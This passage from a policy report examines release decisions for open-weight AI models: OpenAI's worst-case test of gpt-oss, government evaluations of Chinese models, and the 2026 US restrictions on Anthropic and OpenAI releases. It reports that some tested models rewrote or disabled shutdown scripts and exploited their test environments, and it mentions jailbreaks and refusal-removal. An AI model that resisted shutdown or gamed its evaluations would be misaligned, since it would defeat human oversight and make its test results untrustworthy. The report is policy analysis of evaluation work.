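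Wallace and colleagues recognised that a series of small advances could add up, so they wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The relative argument also applied only to biology. In cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, not with other open models, so only the absolute argument supported release. In biology, both arguments supported release, so OpenAI never had to decide which should prevail.

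### How much more a real attacker could do

The researchers measured something slightly short of a true "worst case". According to the model card, the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, since better tools or methods could raise them substantially. The hacking practice included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the surrounding tools were basic. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the researchers did not test whether putting it back would make the model more capable.

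OpenAI did look for easy gains elsewhere. In biology, asking many copies of the model and taking the most common answer made no difference. In hacking, none of the extra methods it tried added more than four percentage points. This is decent evidence that an attacker using the methods of mid-2025 would not have found an easy improvement that OpenAI had missed.

Persistence would have helped more. An attacker who fails can try again, so the researchers estimated how the share of challenges solved at least once grows with the number of attempts, *k*. They fitted the curve

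$$100 \cdot \left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* allows for the fact that a model tends to fail repeatedly in the same way. On this estimate, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer could afford that. Someone trying to break into a hospital's live network would probably set off alarms long before the last attempt.

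The budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker was probably reasonable. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, and the assumed budget was of the same order. Limits on an attacker's expertise and data are harder to estimate. METR noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider better-resourced groups, and gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download those weights for free. This route is quite likely, because adapting open models and sharing the results is one of their main uses.

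The other difficulty is that the test took place in 2025, but the weights will be available indefinitely. A fixed model becomes more useful as people build better software around it. The experiment gives some evidence of this, since much of the improvement in biology came from better use of a web browser. Newer models can also write better training material than o3, which the researchers used to plant errors in laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find.

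This matters only up to a point, because by the time such tools exist, attackers can usually download a stronger model and use the tools with that. Later improvements therefore weaken the absolute argument for gpt-oss more than the relative one. A cautious developer would leave a margin below the threshold to allow for these improvements, and OpenAI's margin in biology was thin.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

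OpenAI showed a draft of the method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. In response to the review, OpenAI improved the test by adding, for example, practice material on faulty laboratory procedures and a new set of questions based on unpublished procedures, which a model could not have seen in training.

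OpenAI turned down several urgent requests, including one about attackers who combine models. A reviewer had asked it to measure how far an open model could help where a stronger closed model refuses to answer. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little, because most of the test questions are harmless and closed models rarely refuse them. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, since an attacker could still use a closed model for the innocent-looking steps and gpt-oss for the rest.

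METR's main complaint was about the threshold for rating a model High. It asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process", and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. METR counted this request as only partly met.

Whether a model passes a test can depend on the threshold, so readers need to know which one counts. On the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, every model scored above 63%, which would put a human expert ahead of four fifths of the others, but none reached 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers taken together.

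The review was also deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

This process was fairly open for a company deciding about its own model, but it would not be enough for an agreement between governments. A Chinese official could repeat some of the tests on the published weights but could not check OpenAI's conclusion, because the criteria for High were private. American officials would be in the same position if a Chinese company used an unpublished threshold.

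### After gpt-oss

Later in 2025 OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes them as versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to judge whether text breaks rules written by the user. Since the extra training was for a narrow task, the August estimate for gpt-oss probably covers most of their risk.

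More organisations have adopted the principle of OpenAI's test than its full procedure. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai follows the same principle, and DeepSeek has tested models without safeguards. OpenAI's method has two parts, and removing refusals is the cheaper one. The other, training a model to be as dangerous as possible, requires specialist data, expensive computing and people who know how to use both, which smaller developers may not have.

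Closed models have since moved far beyond o3. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it rated a model Critical for the first time. That model, Astra, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

In September 2026, Mozilla reported that open models lagged closed ones by about four months on average. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests long tasks carried out through typed commands, while Sol scored 88.8. Gpt-oss had failed at long tasks when tested on hacking.

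If a developer repeated OpenAI's test on one of the leading open models of late 2026, the altered model would therefore probably score well above o3 in cybersecurity, and the absolute argument for releasing gpt-oss would no longer apply. The relative argument might still support release, because other open models of similar strength are already public.

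## Government and independent tests of Chinese open-weight models

OpenAI tested gpt-oss itself, against criteria it kept private. Outsiders can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer, because they can download the weights. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) do so regularly. Private groups test these models too. Concordia AI, which wrote a release framework with Z.ai, published an assessment of a DeepSeek model in November 2026.

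The testers broadly agree that the best Chinese open models trail the best American closed ones by some months. They have not named a score above which a developer should keep its weights private.

### Capability, propensity and refusal

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, such as turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as rewriting the script meant to shut it down during an ordinary task. Refusal is when a model declines a user's harmful request.

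A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model may know a great deal of virology but refuse to discuss it, or have a strong tendency to try to avoid shutdown but lack the skill to succeed. Capability matters most when deciding whether to publish weights, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain its tendencies and refusals fairly cheaply, while adding a new ability takes much more skill and money.

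### How CAISI compares models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than V3.1. K2 Thinking scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss on one of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks, CVE-Bench (50.5 to 42.2), but lower on the other, Cybench (40.0 to 49.5).

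By 2026 CAISI was combining its benchmarks into a single scale, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model *i* an ability *θ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

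CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

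CAISI expresses the gap in months by finding an earlier American model of similar ability and checking when it came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared to match American models only two months older.

The scale gives equal weight to five subjects, including hacking, so a model can be further behind overall than in the ability that worries a government. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

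### AISI's estimate for hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

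On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap comes from these two comparisons, so the range is not a statistical margin of error. The equivalent gap for open models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months.

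DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how far the estimate can move with the test.

| Basis of comparison | Closest closed model | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

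All four figures could be accurate, since DeepSeek V4 Pro may be good at short, well-defined problems but worse at following a long plan. AISI notes that when a model stalls on the network, the result doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of its plan. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general ability between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on outside data.

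Price is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of a line

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. They published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

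They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the program and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

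On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.

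If the American and Chinese governments had used these results to decide whether Moonshot could publish K3, the answer would have depended on the threshold they chose. K3 had completed at least one full attack on the simulated network, but it fell short of success in half the runs and of full control of a target on ExploitBench. A relative threshold would also have given different answers depending on the comparison, since K3 was ahead of the best open model of June but far behind the best closed ones.

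To choose between these lines, the governments would have to judge how many real attacks a model at each level would make possible and how well the likely victims could defend themselves. Testers can help with both questions. The governments would also have to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for the benefits of open models, which is a political question.

Small samples are also a practical problem. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to above 40%. If a company's right to publish depended on that rate, both sides would want many more runs and would need to agree on the number beforehand.

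### What the lag means for negotiators

AISI's estimate of the lag between closed and open models can give a rough idea of how long governments have to act. Suppose a closed American model comes out on 1 December 2026 and turns out to have a dangerous hacking ability that no earlier model had. A lag of four to seven months puts the first open model with the same ability between 1 April and 1 July 2027.

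Negotiators would have less time than that. Under the table's assumptions, testers need a month to confirm the ability, and a developer needs a month's notice to change a planned release.

| Event | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model comes out | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Testers confirm the ability | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Latest date for an agreement | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
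| Open equivalent expected | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Time left to negotiate | 2 months | 5 months |

In 2026, the United States and China held the first session of their dialogue four months after agreeing to it. At that speed, they could not settle a limit from scratch in the shorter case, and probably not in the longer one. They would do better to agree in advance on which abilities matter and how to test for them, so that they would only have to decide whether a given model exceeds the limit.

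The example assumes that the lag stays at its July level, although it was longer a year earlier. It also assumes that models with equal scores are equally dangerous, and that no leading open developer withholds its model. It counts time from the closed model's release, but a developer usually learns what its model can do weeks or months before then, so an early private warning would give governments more time. The seven-month figure is arguably more relevant to the ability to carry out whole attacks, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also warns against applying its figures to anything other than hacking, so the example does not cover biological weapons.

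The largest uncertainty is whether open developers can match a sudden jump in capability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. In July, AISI would not predict whether open models would match those gains after the usual lag of four to seven months, which would fall between August and November.

Kimi K3, in July, was well short of that level. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares it with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, but they performed about equally well overall. That is a lag of about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". This is only one case, but it is the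 best available check on the July estimate. The open model caught up after the first US–China session on AI, held in September, and before any confirmed second session.

### Refusal rates and downloaded models

In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. The model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

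This matters to a company that wants to build a chatbot on R1-0528, but much less for deciding whether to release weights, because a serious attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. A well-known technique called abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and removes it from the weights. CAISI therefore treats its refusal tests on open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse those models.

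Even without tampering, refusal depends heavily on how a user frames the task. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require working attacks but include no stated malicious purpose, and it refused none. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

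Jailbreaks also work on closed models. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds that worked across many kinds of request on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But those companies can fix the problem for all users on their own servers. For an open model, a threshold based on refusal rates would reward a developer for adding protection that a downloader can remove, without reducing the model's dangerous ability.

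### DeepSeek and the shutdown scripts

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tests the model's abilities, tendencies and refusals. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It compares the model with an earlier version from April, two other Chinese open models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but the report states that the company had no part in designing, running or approving it, and that the fee did not depend on the results.

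DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology it beat human experts on some benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might make tasks such as fixing a failed laboratory experiment easier.

The results on propensity were less reassuring, as the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant loss-of-control tests. Guardrails reduced this to 12%, which is roughly the rate to expect when people use the model through a protected service. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the higher rate unless they add their own guardrails.

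Neither number is an estimate of how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Concordia AI often saw signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested. A model that suspects this might behave better than usual, or treat the shutdown script as part of the puzzle. Concordia AI also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, so resisting shutdown would probably achieve little at present. A more capable successor with the same tendency would be more worrying.

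Instructions also make a large difference. Fangcun AI, an independent safety group in Beijing, tested another DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when it was only warned that it would be stopped, and in 2% to 2.6% when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. A careful company can add that instruction, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants an agent that is hard to stop.

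Jailbreaks designed for the model also lowered its safety scores by 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, most in biology. For this reason, Concordia AI argues that a model with weaker dangerous abilities is not necessarily safer to deploy. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told The Next Web that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", making a similar point about Z.ai's models.

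That is a good argument for fixing safeguards, but it does not help much in deciding where to set a release threshold, because some people will run the downloaded model without safeguards.

### Sources of error

Weak elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, makes a dangerous model look safer than it is. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without an answer format that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and Concordia AI reached its DeepSeek model only through an API. None of the three trained a model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

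Leaked questions can raise scores, because a model trained on a benchmark's tasks may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. CAISI guards against this with PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites programs in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored about four points below Opus 4.6 on a well-known public software test, but about 18 points below it on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar pattern. Leaks may explain part of the difference, but so may the difficulty of the tasks, since rewriting a whole program is harder than fixing a single fault. Concordia AI also checked for leaks, and found that the model it was testing sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment.

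The software around a model also affects the result. An agent needs a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output, and a limit on how long it can keep trying. CAISI uses the same setup for every model where it can, which makes comparisons fair but may suit some models better than others. This is probably why its scores on the public software test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. A threshold between those scores would have allowed the model based on one report and blocked it based on the other.

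Different testers can also form different impressions of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the security company's tests on its own copy of K3. The model was especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting publicly known techniques. K3's score of zero for full control on ExploitBench does not reflect this skill, because that benchmark covers one very well-defended piece of software.

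The hardest error to measure is the gap between a model's test results and the harm it could do in practice. In The Last Ones, no defenders watch the network, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately included a route to the target, so a real company is usually harder to attack. But the model works alone in the test, while a real attacker could help it whenever it got stuck. The gap is even larger in biology, because testers have only stand-ins for the real task.

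When a release cannot be undone, underestimating a model's capabilities is a worse mistake than overestimating them. This is another reason to leave a margin below the level of capability that governments fear.

### CAISI's tests and American competition

Beijing has grounds to doubt CAISI's neutrality. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear "that American AI dominates". The announcement lists assessing the state of international AI competition among CAISI's tasks and describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership. The evaluation also covered price, popularity and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which might interest a buyer but do not bear on whether a model could help cause mass harm.

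CAISI's test conditions could add to the suspicion. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the American models' external filters when measuring capability and turned them on when measuring safety. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters both times. This makes the American models look more capable and safer. The choice is defensible because a downloaded model comes without filters, but the safety comparison reflects how companies distribute their models more than how well they trained them.

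There are good replies to criticism of CAISI's method. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly. It has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

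Other testers reached similar conclusions. AISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Beijing might not consider AISI independent, because it belongs to a close American ally. But Concordia AI is Chinese and DeepSeek was paying it, and it still ranked DeepSeek's model below GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agency that wanted to advertise American leadership would be tempted to understate Chinese models' capabilities. If CAISI does this, the true lag is shorter than its figures suggest. In talks about a release limit, such a bias would help Chinese companies, because a model that looks weak is easier to publish.

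The reply is weakest on private tests. Chinese officials cannot check a PortBench score because the questions are private, and CAISI cannot publish them without ruining the test. Each country could instead write its own secret tests and see whether the results agree. American testers can already run such tests on any Chinese open model, but Chinese testers can reach closed American models only through the public service, with its filters in place, unless the developers give them the kind of access CAISI has.

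## Claude Mythos and the US restrictions on closed models in 2026

AISI and CAISI measure how capable a model is but do not say when a developer should hold it back. In April 2026 Anthropic made that decision for one of its models, and in June the US government began to make or influence such decisions too. All these models were closed, so the companies could still control who used them.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

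Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing, Restricts Access to Claude Mythos Cyber Model*. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working attacks with little human help. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic rated the model's skill above that of all but the best human security researchers. AISI's tests also showed an unusually large jump in capability.

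Anthropic wanted software defenders to have these abilities first, so its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access for cybersecurity work only, with up to $100 million in usage credits. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the project began with 12 American technology and financial companies whose systems support critical infrastructure. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable tool.

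At this stage, the company itself set the limits on access, based on what the model could do. It chose partners mainly for the software they maintained.

Choosing which organisations should have access became harder when foreign governments and businesses asked for it. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the government approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. But the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's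 next release.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had planned to sign an earlier version at a ceremony with technology executives, but the White House cancelled it hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly prompted the cancellation. The most prominent public objection was that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's early access period from 90 days to 30.

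The order, published in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify.

The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. The developer can choose those partners together with the government.

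This capability threshold is unusual because crossing it leads to a review, not a ban on release. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking would presumably fall outside it. Because the level is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it is fixed or moves with the best available models.

Trump cited his general authority as president and no specific law that would let him license AI models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that he could not lawfully have made the system mandatory without such a law. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is still real progress, because any later mandatory system would need a way to show that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

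The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because AISI helped test Anthropic's safeguards before the company's June release.

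### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another matter. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had cited Mythos when he described the planned AI dialogue after the Beijing summit in May. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's.

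The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. He wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

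Under Lutnick's ban, Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" notice, a private letter telling one company that it needs a licence to export something. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this legal basis a poor fit because the rule concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals in general.

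A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive the model's answers, not its weights, and the department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its lawyers might reply that access makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review points out that the same rules do not restrict sharing compiled programs with foreigners in the United States, although skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

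Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak added little marginal risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested this more fully, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write.

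If that is right, the order kept very little from a foreign attacker, who could have used a Chinese model instead. The tests do not completely settle the matter, because they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the same bypass might have yielded more on other software. Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, but they published no evidence.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

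By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The finding on the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because doubts about them had apparently led to the order.

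Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks so that companies and governments could agree on when one is serious. Anthropic's version scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily someone could learn the technique.

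### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models, but only to a small first group, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at around 20 organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had raised concerns. The administration was to approve customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear.

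This time the government made a request without using any legal power, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best models in an evening, so the request must have been hard to refuse.

OpenAI had its own public threshold, and judged Sol, the strongest of the three models, to be below the Critical level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI also wrote that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

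CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed on 9 July. A source told Curi and Caputo that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official's statement is correct as a reading of the June order, but it is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which required such permission for foreign users.

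### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. It covers frontier models in general, whereas the June restrictions applied to particular releases. The companies committed to internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). As the title suggests, the obligation is moral, though Congress could legislate later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

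The reported terms cover how a company supervises itself, but do not include a level of capability at which it must withhold a model. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model, did not sign.

### What would work for open weights

Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw a model with hundreds of millions of potential users. If it had published the weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter three days later would have affected only the copies on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners. The new filter would have protected only people who chose to install it. The company also could not have cut off one telecommunications firm, or any other user, that had saved the files.

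Open release would also have removed the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since anyone with the weights could have stripped Fable 5's safeguards. Most of the argument in June was about how well those safeguards worked, which hardly matters for an open model. On Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks, methods of stripping an open model's safeguards would score high for breadth and ease of discovery almost automatically. The remaining question would be how much more an attacker could do with the model than with existing tools.

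Staged access can still work before the weights are public. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, and a developer could run its own version of Glasswing by letting defenders use the model through the company's servers and fix the software vulnerabilities it finds. The fixes remain in place after the weights are published, when the developer no longer controls the model. How much this helps depends on whether ordinary users install the fixes in time, and it does little against biological misuse.

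Testing before release carries over more completely, and matters more, because the developer gets only one chance to act on the result.

The legal power used in June would in one respect fit model weights better than it fit Fable 5. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves probably counts as releasing technology. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government would have to act before the weights were published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

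Stopping an American company from publishing also raises a free speech question. Earlier court decisions treated published computer code as protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights qualify, but would build speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

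None of this gives Washington much power over a Chinese developer. When Moonshot trains a model in China and uploads it from there, Beijing is far better placed than Washington to stop the release.

### Discretion and unpublished criteria

| Government step | Legal power | Capability criterion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
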